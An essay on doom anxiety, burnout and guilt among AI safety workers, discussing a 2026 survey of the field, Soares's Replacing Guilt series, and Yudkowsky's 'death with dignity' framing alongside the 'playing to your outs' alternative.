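# Staying effective in AI safety work amid doom anxiety and existential dread

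## What people in AI safety report, and what causes it

AI safety work is research, policy, advocacy and support work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has only about 1,100 full-time workers, 600 in technical roles and 500 in non-technical ones, up from roughly 400 in 2022. A larger group of students, fellows and people in other careers would like to join them. Many people in both groups think that AI may well cause human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. People in the field call the probability they give to that outcome p(doom), and their estimates range from a few percent to near certainty.

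People who believe this and try to act on it often find the work hard to bear, and they have written a good deal of advice for one another, mostly on two online forums. LessWrong belongs to the rationalist community, whose members try to improve their own reasoning and took up AI risk early. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways of spending money and careers that do the most good. Most of the writers work in AI safety, and a few are therapists or coaches. They usually write about chronic strain, meaning lasting trouble with rest, boundaries and motivation in someone who still functions and has no clinical disorder.

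An essay on motivation does not treat clinical anxiety or depression. Someone who has lost interest in nearly everything for weeks, who cannot get through ordinary days, or who thinks about suicide needs a doctor or a therapist, whatever they believe about AI. This need is easy to miss in AI safety because a depressed person in the field already has an argument for despair and may mistake symptoms of the illness for a conclusion they reached by reasoning.

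### The 2026 survey

The best numbers on how people in the field are doing come from a 2026 survey by Spencer Greenberg's team. Greenberg, the founder of Clearer Thinking, which publishes psychological tools, presented the results that June in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with social impact. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Most were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

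Most respondents found the work psychologically hard, though very few appeared to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression. The most common problem was difficulty switching off from work (68%). Respondents also reported imposter syndrome (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%), anxiety or worry (54%), hopelessness and depression (29%, combined in one survey item), and fear of their own or other people's death (22%). The median respondent reported six problems. Just over half (52%) said these problems hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

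Clearer Thinking recruited respondents through an open call on the EA Forum, addressed to people who were working, or had worked, on existential risk, AI safety, climate change, animal welfare, global health and other causes. The call announced a survey about psychological challenges, so people who had some were the most likely to click. The published figures also combine AI with the other causes. For both reasons, the survey does not show that 68% of AI safety workers cannot switch off. About 80 people responded, according to a written summary by Rodriguez (2026), and even a perfectly random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. That is too imprecise to rank imposter syndrome, burnout, guilt and anxiety reliably.

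Respondents also rated how hard the work had been on their mental health, but the scale started at zero, so they could not report that it had helped. A couple of people complained about this, because hopelessness had been among their worst troubles and had eased once they had something to do. Others reported that their anxiety fell when they began working on the problem. The survey can therefore measure harm, but it cannot show whether the work, on balance, leaves people worse off than worrying about AI while doing some other job.

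### From excitement to burnout

Rodriguez also spoke to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks, and they described a typical course that often starts with a high. Newcomers have learned something that seems true, enormous and widely ignored, and have also found a community and a purpose. Rodriguez recalled this stage in her own life with some embarrassment, and Greenberg said that special knowledge about the fate of the world attracts people in many movements.

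People also report a constant, low-grade sense of emergency. They check the news and social media compulsively and feel that they cannot slow down while the situation is so urgent. Clinicians call this constant watch for danger hypervigilance. Over time the stress turns into burnout, often through a cycle in which someone overworks, neglects sleep and friends, crashes, and then overworks again. One survey respondent described having "swung between being frantic and anxious" and being too burnt out to do much. Some people become hopeless instead as they realize how hard the problem is.

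Rodriguez thought the survey supported the middle part of this story. It shows that the complaints exist, but people answered only once, so it can't show that one stage follows another. The evidence for the sequence comes from the therapists' memories of their clients, who had all sought help. People who had the early high and then settled into a tolerable job would not have been among those clients.

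Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist with clients in the field, published a more detailed list three years earlier in *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* (2023). He illustrates each problem with a character. Alex, an engineer at an anti-ageing company, decides that AI will bring either doom or utopia, quits, and wonders whether flossing is still worthwhile. Bella cannot bear not knowing how much time is left, and her therapist makes it worse by treating the fear as irrational. Chang lives far from any hub of the field and feels like a stranger at a family birthday. Dmitry, a student, neglects everything else until he burns out. Ezra applies to several organisations, is rejected by all of them and takes a job elsewhere. Francesca finds the arguments for the danger sound, but doubts herself because so many eminent scientists are unconcerned by them.

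A reader objected that he had all six problems but did not work in AI safety. Ivanov agreed that they were not unique to the field, but said he saw them far more often in his AI safety clients than in his others. This is about as close as the literature comes to a comparison group, and it is one therapist's impression of his own clients. The list is also more mixed than its title suggests. Alex and Bella are distressed by the subject itself, but Ezra's distress comes from the job market, and a junior lawyer could have the same problem as Dmitry.

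### The subject or the job

That ambiguity became an open dispute in August 2026, when Julian Hazell, who works in the field and wrote of his own anxiety about AI, drew attention to Greenberg's figures on the EA Forum and asked what could be done. Hazell also gave an estimate that the field loses 6 to 7% of its output to mental health problems, with an 80% interval of about 3 to 13%. It came from a back-of-the-envelope calculation by an AI model, Fable 5. Hazell said he had only skimmed the result, though he guessed that the true loss was larger. For 1,100 workers, the estimate would amount to the labour of about 70 people, but nobody has measured the actual loss. One reply pointed out that the belief that makes people anxious also makes them change careers and work hard. A calculation that counts only the anxiety leaves out the work that the belief motivates.

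The main disagreement was about causes. Several of Hazell's readers replied that the figures reflected the strain of thinking about catastrophe. A commenter called Bene thought this explanation was partly true but also flattering. Bene suggested that AI safety might simply have recreated a familiar kind of workplace, with long hours, weak boundaries, perfectionism and competition for status, and that its members might prefer the grander explanation. Bene compared Greenberg's numbers with figures for early-career academics, which an AI model had helped to find. Those figures come from two large surveys by the journal *Nature*, a meta-analysis of studies of doctoral students, and two small studies in Australia and Berlin.

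| Greenberg's respondents | Early-career academics | Academic sample |
|---|---|---|
| 68% had difficulty switching off | 78% ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns | *Nature*, 2019: 6,320 PhD students |
| 60% reported imposter syndrome | 42% had frequent imposter thoughts | 302 Australian PhD students |
| 54% reported anxiety or worry | 17% had clinically significant anxiety symptoms | Meta-analysis: 15,626 PhD students in nine studies |
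| 29% reported hopelessness or depression | 24% had clinically significant depressive symptoms | The same meta-analysis |
| 32% reported loneliness or isolation | 24% were severely or very severely lonely | 222 Berlin doctoral researchers, during the pandemic |
| 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% had considered leaving over work-related mental health | *Nature*: 7,600 postdocs |

Almost no row in the table compares the same thing. Ranking work–life balance among one's concerns is different from failing to switch off in the evening. Ticking a box for "anxiety or worry" is a much looser criterion than a clinical questionnaire, so the gap between 54% and 17% is close to meaningless. Greenberg's own clinical screening is a better match for the meta-analysis, and he found very few cases with it. Taken at face value, that would put his respondents in better clinical health than the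 average doctoral student, but his sample is too small and self-selected to support that claim. The table shows only that complaints of this kind are common among ambitious young people whose work has nothing to do with extinction, so high rates alone are not evidence that the subject causes them.

Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the comparison with academia, which has poor pay, too many PhDs and no job security. AI safety has plenty of money, yet its rates are as bad or worse, so the commenter argued that something else must be contributing, with exposure to catastrophic risk the obvious candidate. That would be a fair inference if AI safety lacked academia's problems, but Bene replied that much of the field's work is temporary.

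Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run training programmes, expected research fellowships to take 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026 and other fellowships about 300. That is roughly twice the number of full-time workers counted a year before. The fellowship figure counts places over a year, many of them short, while the worker figure counts jobs at one moment, but temporary posts are clearly a substantial part of the field.

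It is less certain what fellows do next. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* covers 647 profiles from nine fellowships and reports that 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship, and 11.1% had done one afterwards. The data come from LinkedIn and cover perhaps a third to a half of all alumni, and people who have left the field have less reason to list a fellowship there. A reader compared repeat fellowships to students doing several internships, which seems a reasonable view of an 11% rate. These figures support Bene's picture less than they first appear to.

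MATS, one of the most competitive research fellowships, provides the closest look at job insecurity. In spring 2024 it ran a four-month extension for 36 fellows, who generally had to secure their own grants. About five months after it ended, 18 of them answered a follow-up. A third were doing independent research, 22% were in PhD programmes, and three (17%) had no paid position. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a leading AI company and had done so. The sample is tiny, and MATS's figures for the share at established organisations range from 6% to about 17% depending on the definition. Still, these fellows had already passed a severe selection, and MATS called the lack of funding and of a professional environment a high risk to their well-being.

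Bene's rebuttal therefore holds for people trying to get into the field, but less well for those with a permanent post and a good salary. The published survey results do not show how many respondents had such a job. Without a control group, nobody can say how much of the strain comes from each source. Two populations can report similar rates for different reasons. A useful first step would be to split Greenberg's answers by cause area and type of contract. Insecurity would look like a less important cause if salaried AI safety staff reported as much strain as fellows on three-month stipends. The same would be true of the prospect of extinction if people working on global health reported as much strain as people working on AI.

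### Two sets of remedies

If AI risk itself is causing the distress, people need helpers who understand the subject. A standard exercise in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which treats distress by changing habits of thought and behaviour, is to weigh the evidence for a worry. Greenberg thinks this backfires with someone who has already weighed it and concluded that the danger is real. Bella's therapist made much the same mistake. For this reason, Hazell would like a vetted network of therapists with clients in the field, and *Mental health support for those working on AI risks and policy?* proposes building therapy or resilience sessions into fellowships and workplaces and adding free services, for around $300,000 in all.

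It is less clear that a shortage of therapists holds people back. A coach who replied to Hazell counted 80 providers in one directory for the effective altruism community and 122 members in a channel for coaches and therapists. Yet outside conferences, the coach had received only about a dozen enquiries from that community in nearly five years. Hazell had tried the existing directories and found them of little use. Both accounts can be true if help exists but people do not hear of it or cannot tell which providers are good. A specialist is also not always necessary. Behavioural activation, one of the most effective treatments for depression, does not require the therapist to settle any question about AI. Patients schedule things they used to enjoy, predict how much they will enjoy them, and compare the prediction with what happened.

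Rethink Wellbeing runs free, peer-guided CBT groups and was planning to make AI safety a priority for its next round in November 2026. Its operations lead wrote that earlier groups, which recruited effective altruists in general, suggested a possible gain of 4 to 8 productive hours a week. The operations lead gave no comparison group, sample size or explanation of how the hours were counted. People tend to join such programmes at a low point, and many would have recovered somewhat anyway. On a 40-hour week, the gain would be 10 to 20%, which is more than the total loss Hazell's model estimated for the average worker, though participants may well have started out worse than average. A trial that used people on a waiting list for comparison could test the estimate and would be easy enough to run.

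If the job is the problem, an employer or funder could change it, while therapy can only treat the people affected one by one. Bene argued that individual support has to grow with the number of people who need it, while fixing how the field takes in newcomers reaches all of them. Longer grants would help, and so would honest information about the odds and career coaching that includes a fallback plan, which MATS proposed after its follow-up. But money alone will not create stable jobs. In 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, MATS learned that organisations lack senior people to supervise juniors, and so hire only those who need little supervision. More and better managers would make room for new staff, and could also tell a junior researcher that the day's work was enough. The commenter who disagreed with Bene fairly replied that academia has known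 about its own crisis for decades and has not solved it.

Friends outside the field can help too. Greenberg described people competing for esteem over who can work themselves the hardest, and Rodriguez admitted that she found it hard to rest partly because she wanted to be admired. Someone whose friends all work on AI risk gets no break from that competition. But outsiders can do little for someone who needs to talk through a hard problem with a person who understands it. One reply to Hazell came from a worker in another safety-critical industry, where people with the same job at different companies met regularly to compare technical problems. The meetings weren't intended as support groups, and the worker realised only later that they had served as one.

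The two diagnoses are easier to tell apart in one person than across the field. If a fellow's dread lifts for a month whenever a grant comes through, that suggests it comes at least partly from insecure funding, and the fellow should probably work on a backup plan before looking for a therapist who knows about AI. Someone who has a secure job and a considerate manager but still lies awake over the next model release has more reason to start with the therapist.

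## Guilt and obligation as reasons to work

More than half of Greenberg's respondents reported guilt, and many people who feel it don't want to lose it, because they think it gets them to work. Guilt-based motivation means making oneself work by threatening to feel bad for not doing enough. It differs from regret, which is only the wish that one had acted differently and can pass once one has learned the lesson, and from shame, which concerns one's standing with other people. It also differs from caring about an outcome, which means wanting the outcome itself. A researcher who hears that a colleague has already run her experiment is relieved if she wanted the result, but if she works from guilt she may feel worse, because she contributed nothing.

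In *Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries*, Molho, Soraperra and colleagues report an experiment in which 7,978 people decided how to split money with someone else. To separate guilt from shame, the researchers varied guilt by changing what participants knew about the consequences of their choice, and shame by changing whether others could observe it. They concluded that guilt makes people behave better towards others. So guilt can work, at least for a single choice where someone obviously loses out, but deciding how hard to work for years is a different kind of problem.

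The best-known case against using guilt for that purpose is *Replacing Guilt*, a series of about forty blog posts by Nate Soares, a former programmer who went on to lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations. He wrote it over nearly a year, around 2015, with effective altruists particularly in mind. Some of the people he describes binge on television and then punish themselves into working the next day. Others feel guilty whenever they stop before they are exhausted. Most of his examples come from ordinary life, such as messy bedrooms, homework and late software projects.

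### The five parts of the series

Soares starts with what he calls listless guilt, the vague sense that one is wasting one's life. He often finds it in people who have argued themselves out of caring about anything because they believe everyone only pursues their own satisfaction and altruism is a pleasant lie. One argument for that view is that people have direct access only to their own minds. Akash's *A summary of every Replacing Guilt post* gives the reply that we lack full access to our own minds too, and that we can care about things outside them. Someone who accepts this can look for something in the world worth changing. The guilt may remain, but it will be about something specific. Most people in AI safety have already reached this stage.

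In the second part, Soares asks readers to stop using "should" as a reason to act. In *Not because you should*, he tells a friend who can't make herself clean her room to stop trying to force herself. Either she will find that she doesn't mind the mess, or she will start to worry about it, which would show that part of her wants a clean room. He applies the same test to someone torn between buying an ice cream and giving the money to a malaria charity. If giving up the "should" leaves that person feeling hollow, they have learned that they want to help. Soares admits that others will feel only relief and will give less. He expects far more charity is lost because people resent their duties, but he has no figures for either group.

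Part three is for people who know what they want to do but aren't doing it. Soares thinks many of them try to get as much as possible done today, when the total over years is what counts. He compares them to a runner who starts a marathon at a sprint and then feels bad about slowing down. He wants people to work as hard as they can sustain, and he doesn't recommend a 40-hour week. *Not yet gods* (Soares, 2015) traces much self-blame to overestimating what one could have done, as if a person could change an ingrained habit just by deciding to. As an exercise in self-compassion, Soares suggests imagining one's own child making the same mistake at the same age, and then seeing whether any of the warmth one feels for the child carries over to oneself. This doesn't require making excuses, since one can feel for a recruit who fails boot camp and still agree that the recruit failed.

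The fourth part is about looking at a bad world without being crushed by it. People who pass a beggar tend to look away, blame a political party or feel guilty, and Soares sees all of these as ways to cut the pain short. He would rather they stay with the pain and turn it into resolve. When every option is bad, he advises taking the least bad one without suffering over the choice.

The final part describes the frame of mind he hopes will replace guilt. It consists mainly of desperation, recklessness and defiance, which he calls "dubious virtues". Desperation means holding nothing back when something important is at stake, recklessness means committing fully to the best plan available even if it is a poor one, and defiance means opposing a broken world by reflex. This is odd advice for someone who already sleeps too little, and a reader who skipped part three could easily finish the series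 working harder than before.

### Guilt as a failed threat

The practical core of the series is an argument about deterrence, which goes roughly like this:

1. Guilt works like a threat. People attach it to the futures they want to avoid, so that they will steer away from them.
2. A threat has succeeded when nobody needs to carry it out. People who would feel terrible about hitting a stranger mostly never hit one.
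3. Guilt that arrives every day is therefore a threat that fails every day.
4. Guilt is costly when it arrives. It makes work harder, the lost work brings more guilt, and the spiral can end in depression.
5. So people should keep guilt for things they almost never do. If they keep doing something they dislike, they should study what sets it off, change one thing and see what happens.

The third step is hasty. Police hand out speeding fines every day, and most drivers may still go slower than they would without the fines. A student who feels guilty about two wasted afternoons a week might waste four if the guilt went away. Frequent guilt shows that guilt often fails to deter, but whether it is worth the harm it does depends on how the student would behave without it. Soares bases his view of that on his own experience and the people he has met.

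The argument is much stronger when a person would feel guilty whatever they did. Speeding fines work because drivers can avoid them by slowing down. One of Greenberg's respondents, whom Rodriguez quoted in the 80,000 Hours interview, wrote that because the need is effectively unlimited, "no amount of work registers as enough". If someone will feel guilty whether they work four hours or ten, guilt gives them no reason to prefer either.

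*Guilt that doesn't track performance*, a post on the EA Forum, suggests checking whether the guilt has shrunk after a full day on something important. If it hasn't, more work is unlikely to help. The post suggests creating the stopping points that the work lacks, such as fixed hours, projects with a defined end and a small ritual for finishing. Soares likewise thinks it is a mistake to treat rest as the reward for finishing, since the work never ends. He would give rest a regular share of the week, like any other activity that has to continue indefinitely.

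### One late night

Suppose a researcher who normally works eight hours a day stops at seven in the evening. She feels guilty over dinner, works again from eight until midnight, and gets nothing done for the next two days, losing sixteen hours of work to gain four. If this happens every couple of weeks, she is in the cycle of sprint and collapse that Rodriguez's therapists described.

Soares would first have her say exactly what she thinks she should have done. "More" is too vague, but "finish the analysis for Thursday's meeting" is specific enough. Next she asks whether it would be all right never to finish it. If so, she can drop it. If not, she has found her own reason to want it done, perhaps that a colleague can't start without it. Then she asks whether she could have finished it that evening at a pace she can sustain. The two lost days suggest she couldn't, so she has no good reason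 to feel guilty about stopping at seven.

She needs to change her habit of going back to work after dinner. She could note what happened before each late night, such as a message from someone still at work or an unfinished task she was afraid of forgetting. Then she could try one change at a time, such as writing down the next step before she leaves or keeping her laptop at the office. Soares would look for a decision early in the evening, because it is easier to leave the laptop closed at eight than to stop working at ten. If a change fails, she can try another, and she doesn't have to spend a day feeling terrible first.

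Her notes might also show that the late nights are worth it. If she works as well at night as by day, she gains more work than she loses as long as fewer than one late night in four ends in a two-day crash. Someone who crashes one time in ten has a decent reason to work late before a real deadline.

### Whether harshness works

When Soares tries to help people let go of guilt, their most common objection is that they were using it. Greenberg agrees that being hard on oneself often works for high achievers. He calls it "dirty fuel", a phrase he took from Stephen Zerfas, who runs a company that sells meditation retreats. In *How To Pursue Goals without Striving* (2026), an episode of Greenberg's podcast Clearer Thinking, Zerfas defined dirty fuel as mental habits, such as self-criticism and guilt, that may increase productivity but harm well-being. Clean fuel means habits, such as self-compassion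 and play, that help with both.

Zerfas used to be on edge for days after his company set its quarterly goals. He learned to tell himself that he would be all right even if he missed them, and he says he now sleeps better and takes more risks. He believes that anyone with any dirty-fuel habits is losing productivity as well as happiness. This claim is much stronger than Greenberg's, and Zerfas's evidence is mostly his own experience and that of people who chose to attend his retreats.

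Over a few months, three of Soares's readers told him that he had broken their motivation, which is a reason for caution. One cared less about the work, another could no longer force themselves to do it, and a third could no longer use guilt as motivation. Soares answered that he had partly intended this, and that the rest of the series would supply something better. That does little to help someone with a grant report due on Friday. Greenberg's approach is safer. He would keep the old method and try another on a small task, perhaps by working with a friend, promising oneself a reward or starting with the part of a subject that seems interesting.

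Some experimental evidence suggests that being kind to themselves doesn't make people lazy. *Self-Compassion Increases Self-Improvement Motivation* (Breines and Chen, 2012) reports four experiments. In one (also described in Scientific American's *The Self-Compassion Solution*), 86 undergraduates took a difficult vocabulary quiz. The researchers told one group that students commonly found the quiz difficult and that they shouldn't be too hard on themselves. That group then studied longer for another test than either a group given a self-esteem boost or a control group. In another experiment, people who took a self-compassionate view of something they had recently done wrong reported more motivation to make amends and avoid repeating it.

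The researchers didn't encourage any group to be harsh on themselves in any of the four experiments, so the results can't show that self-compassion works better than guilt. Zerfas mistakenly described what sounds like the same research as a comparison with self-critical students. Studying longer for one test is also very different from doing research for a year.

Studies of longer interventions have mostly measured how people feel. *A Randomized Control Trial of a Brief Self-Compassion Intervention* tested a three-week course at a university, and participants' anxiety and depression fell as their self-compassion rose. An earlier meta-analysis of 27 studies found similar improvements, along with less stress and self-criticism. *Testing a Self-Compassion Intervention Among Job Seekers* studied people whose situation was more like that of fellowship applicants, and the intervention improved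 their mood by reducing self-criticism. Feeling better is reason enough for someone who suffers from guilt to try a self-compassion intervention, though it is still unknown whether they would also get more done.

Nobody appears to have tested Soares's *Replacing Guilt* series in a trial. Readers' reports are mixed. Akash thought nearly everyone he knew should at least sample it, but also said he doesn't struggle much with guilt. *Things I didn’t feel that guilty about* is by someone who does struggle with it, and its list of things to feel guilty about includes having read the series and still having "all these unproductive feelings".

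### When the guilt is justified

Ajeya Cotra, who works on AI risk, objects to this whole approach in *The missing mood about EA guilt*. She argues that people who tell effective altruists to drop their guilt wouldn't say the same to an adulterer or an embezzler. She infers that they don't think doing as much good as possible with one's career is a real moral duty, and she wants them to argue for that openly. She compares them to an atheist who coaches a guilty priest to listen to the part of him that wants sex, when it would be more honest to help him keep his vow or tell him that Catholicism is false. Saying that most people don't hold themselves to such a standard doesn't help, because a soldier who has enlisted can be guilty of desertion even though most people never enlist.

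Soares offers a partial answer. He once came home two hours late for a date, without having called, and found his girlfriend worried on the bed. The feeling was like a punch in the gut, and it made him see at once what he had done wrong. He would keep that feeling and drop the days of regret that can follow it. He also thinks guilt is healthy in someone who wants to help and is doing nothing. This deals with particular lapses but not with how much a person owes the world, and Cotra is right that advice about motivation can't settle that question.

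Still, Cotra's working life fits Soares's theory rather well. She says that she works a fair bit more than forty hours a week out of moral obligation, that she could do much more, and that she doesn't spend much energy feeling guilty. Some of her most painful experiences have come from guilt, but she doesn't feel it every evening regardless of what she does. Greenberg has a good question for people who do: which moral standard have they actually broken? If the standard is working 80 hours a week, they can ask whether they would condemn a colleague for working 50.

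Guilt and drive may also come from the same belief. Someone who thinks that lives depend on her work may feel both, and if she calms down by deciding that the stakes are lower, she may also work less. Soares tries to avoid this by asking readers to look harder at the stakes and to stop condemning only themselves. Cotra doubts that she could separate the two. She says that with less sense of obligation, she wouldn't try so hard at ambitious, frightening things and would have a far more relaxed job. But the survey respondents whose anxiety fell once they started working on the problem show that distress can drop while effort rises. People who try to reduce their guilt should therefore track their work as well as their mood. If their important projects stall for a month, the guilt may have been helping them work.

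Rodriguez suspected that some of her guilt had a less noble source. She noticed that she was attached to being one of the few people who could make a difference, and that this was partly why she berated herself over a few extra hours. She said her part was realistically not enormous, but 80,000 Hours also encourages its readers to be ambitious, and she wasn't sure how to reconcile that with humility. Greenberg was more tolerant of the wish to be special. He said it lets people attempt great things, though it can also leave three rescuers fighting over who gets to save a drowning child. He could see why feeling less special might ease her guilt, but the guilt had other sources too, he said, and he would probably start by asking how it was helping her and how it was hurting her.

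Soares suggests a test for how much the wish for admiration motivates someone. A person who gives to charity partly to seem generous imagines that their friends will think them generous regardless, and asks whether they would still give. The researcher at her desk at eleven can imagine that her manager already admires her as much as he ever will, and that nobody will know when she went home. If she would then leave, the wish for admiration was keeping her there, but she still has to judge whether the work needed those hours.

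## Motivation when success looks unlikely

Feeling guilty about stopping for the day makes sense only if more work would help. Some people in AI safety doubt that it would, and a sizeable minority of Greenberg's respondents reported hopelessness or depression. The best-known advice for people in this state came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). On 1 April 2022, he announced on LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy, "death with dignity". The post is still famous enough that *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) begins its review of Yudkowsky and Soares's later book with it.

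Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and would not even try very hard. This made it hard to stay motivated, because doubling a near-zero chance of survival still leaves it near zero. He suggested that people stop tying their feelings to whether humanity survives and try to help it die with slightly more dignity. He defined dignity as a contribution to humanity's log odds of survival.

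*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a sympathetic reader's account, explains why anyone would adopt the odd goal of dying with dignity. Someone who despairs can try to change their psychology, their beliefs or their goals. Few people can change their psychology at will. If they talk themselves into hope, the false belief will distort whatever else they infer from it. Changing their goal does less damage, provided the new goal recommends much the same actions as the old one.

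### Counting in bits

Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1, and a 0.1% chance means odds of 1 to 999. Log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. In base 2, doubling the odds always adds one to the log odds, and Yudkowsky calls that increase one bit of dignity.

| Chance of survival | After one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
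|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 75% | 85.7% | 10.7 |
| 95% | 97.4% | 2.4 |

Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% and raising it from 50% to 66.7% each roughly double the odds, a gain of about one bit, but the second adds about 167 times as much probability. A graph of probability against log odds is S-shaped. Yudkowsky calls it the logistic success curve and thinks humanity is at the flat bottom end. People there who track the probability will see almost no change, whatever they achieve. Counting bits lets them see real progress, since ten bits would take humanity from 0.1% to slightly better than even. Yudkowsky accepted that enough bits could mean survival, but told readers not to get their hopes up.

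### How much of it was a joke

The post ends with an imaginary reader asking whether it is all an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers that of course it is, and hints that people who find this a relief may be happier believing it. Many readers couldn't tell what he meant. One of his colleagues then clarified, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's endorsement, that only the title and that last answer were jokes. The title was funny because neither a high p(doom) nor a way of thinking about it is a strategy. Yudkowsky believed the rest, although "0%" was a loose way of saying "very low".

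The colleague added that MIRI had not given up and did not require its staff to share Yudkowsky's pessimism or his way of motivating himself. In a survey the year before, five MIRI researchers had estimated the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%, so three of them gave humanity at least a 30% chance of avoiding it.

### Yudkowsky's rules

Yudkowsky thinks it's ridiculous to read "dignity" as resignation, because giving up wouldn't raise the odds of survival. He does allow for rest. He didn't regret burning himself out to some degree when survival still looked about 50% likely. But he was now trying a little less hard and felt he could be kind to himself.

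Yudkowsky also rules out lying about how much hope there is, even to keep people calm or to raise money. If good people lie, nobody can learn anything from what they say, and they won't be able to coordinate when a real opportunity comes. He rules out breaking other ethical rules too. He grants that this would be open to argument if it were actually going to save the world, but he expects such schemes to fail and leave only the harm.

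His most useful rule concerns the common argument that "if this plan fails we're all dead anyway, so I may as well assume it works." People who reason this way usually do it more than once. A researcher might assume that her method will detect a dangerous AI system, that the company will stop when she warns it, and that its rivals will stop too. If each assumption has an independent 20% chance of being true, she should think there is only a 0.8% chance that all three are, yet she is planning as if they were.

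Her plan may also do harm in the other 124 cases. If it raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points when all her assumptions hold, but lowers it by 0.2 points when they don't, it does more harm than good on average. Yudkowsky expects any lucky break to come from somewhere nobody planned for. He recommends doing careful work that could be useful in many situations, and keeping a picture of the world accurate enough to notice such a break.

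### Playing to your outs

Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted this strategy but found the phrase demoralising, because most people associate "dying with dignity" with a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. Ladish preferred "playing to your outs", from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind will usually lose if she only tries to limit the damage, so she works out which cards (her "outs") could still win her the game and plays for one of them. In AI safety, this might mean looking for a promising alignment method, exceptionally talented researchers or policies that buy time. Ladish admitted he didn't know of any outs, and was working on things that an out would probably need.

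A leading alignment researcher had told Ladish that Yudkowsky's constant talk of failure had hurt their motivation. This was one piece of evidence that the wording matters, but Ladish didn't know how common the reaction was.

A card player knows what is in her deck, but Joe Collman, commenting on the post, stressed that readers will never know all their outs. A person who can think of only one way to buy time may talk herself into something drastic and ruin chances she never noticed. Collman didn't expect many readers to do this, but thought a few would be enough to do serious harm, since causing a disaster is much easier than solving alignment. Ladish, who had warned against crazy or violent plans, replied that the people drawn to them tend to be bad at carrying them out. His example, Aum Shinrikyo, isn't reassuring, because the cult killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the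 Tokyo subway.

A card player also doesn't care how they win. Another commenter pointed out that an action with very serious downsides might be justified if it improved humanity's chances by 2% but not if it improved them by 0.02%, yet a person who thinks only about winning would take it in both cases. Someone else doubted that a hundred people, each playing to their own outs, would end up working together.

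One of Yudkowsky's defenders argued that people can often tell which of two plans is more dignified even when they can't tell which is more likely to prevent extinction. Similarly, a programmer who can't find a bug may do best to tidy up the code. Choosing the more dignified plan works only if "dignified" means sane and careful. Someone who takes it to mean not making a fuss will keep quiet when they should speak up.

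Nobody has tested either phrase, and people clearly react to them differently. It seems best to try both and watch for the typical mistake with each, which is losing heart with "dignity" and overrating a favourite plan with "outs". They may also suit different moments. One commenter had needed a period of mourning but didn't want to stay in that mood while doing daily tasks.

### Where bits mislead

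A more technical objection is that measuring progress in log-odds of survival counts every bit equally, although a bit raises the probability of survival far more when that probability is near 50% than when it is near 0% or 100%. This matters to anyone who isn't sure how bad things are.

Suppose a researcher is 90% confident in a pessimistic model in which humanity has a 0.1% chance of survival, and puts the other 10% on a model in which the chance is 50%. Project A would add one bit, which means doubling the odds of survival, only if the pessimistic model is right, and Project B would add one bit only if it is wrong. On average, A adds 0.9 bits and B adds 0.1. But A raises the overall chance of survival by only 0.09 percentage points, while B raises it by 1.67. If she wants people to live, she should choose B, even though she thinks it will probably achieve nothing.

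Averaging log odds, measured in bits, can even make ignorance look attractive. If the chance of survival is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%, it is 0.55% overall. Finding out which figure is right doesn't change that average, but it lowers the average log odds to the equivalent of about 0.32%. Someone whose real goal was to raise the average log odds would prefer not to know, which is the kind of self-deception Yudkowsky forbids.

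The researcher can fix this by calculating the overall probability of survival under each project first, then converting it to log odds. Log odds always rise when probability rises, so both measures then favour the same project. A commenter who defended Yudkowsky's idea also treated bits as a short-term guide, useful to someone who expects many more chances to make small gains, and kept probability as the long-term goal.

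Yudkowsky's behaviour fits that reading. He wrote that he had fought hardest when survival looked about 50% likely, because effort changes the probability of survival most at that point. If a bit of log-odds were equally valuable at every probability, he would have had no reason to fight harder then. He seems to have used probability to decide how hard to work, and counted bits to keep himself going once survival looked hopeless.

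### Acting for the worlds where work can help

Rodriguez described a different approach in her 80,000 Hours interview with Greenberg. She divides the possibilities into worlds where humanity is doomed whatever she does, worlds where AI was never a serious danger, and worlds where work like hers could make a difference. She lets herself feel sad about the doomed ones, then acts as if she is in a world where she can help.

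This needn't be the assumption Yudkowsky warns against, though it sounds similar. If an action changes nothing in the doomed worlds, its value depends only on what it does in the others. Choosing it for that reason is ordinary expected-value reasoning and doesn't require believing that we are in a hopeful world. In the example above, the researcher could choose project B while still believing that the pessimistic model is 90% likely to be right.

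Rodriguez would break Yudkowsky's rule if she came to believe the assumption she was only acting on. A researcher can reasonably work on a safety test that will matter only if companies delay their releases, even if the chance of a delay is 20%. But she should give her funder that figure, and she shouldn't go on to assume that the companies will also publish the results. She should also check that the test won't do harm, such as giving false reassurance, if the releases go ahead. Ladish made a similar distinction when he defended working on one necessary part of a plan even if the other parts will probably fail.

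Greenberg replied to Rodriguez that anyone certain of doom is overconfident, and that work can be worth doing without a high probability of success. This is true, but it won't much help someone who puts the chance of survival at 1%, because they already agree that it isn't zero.

### How bad the odds look now

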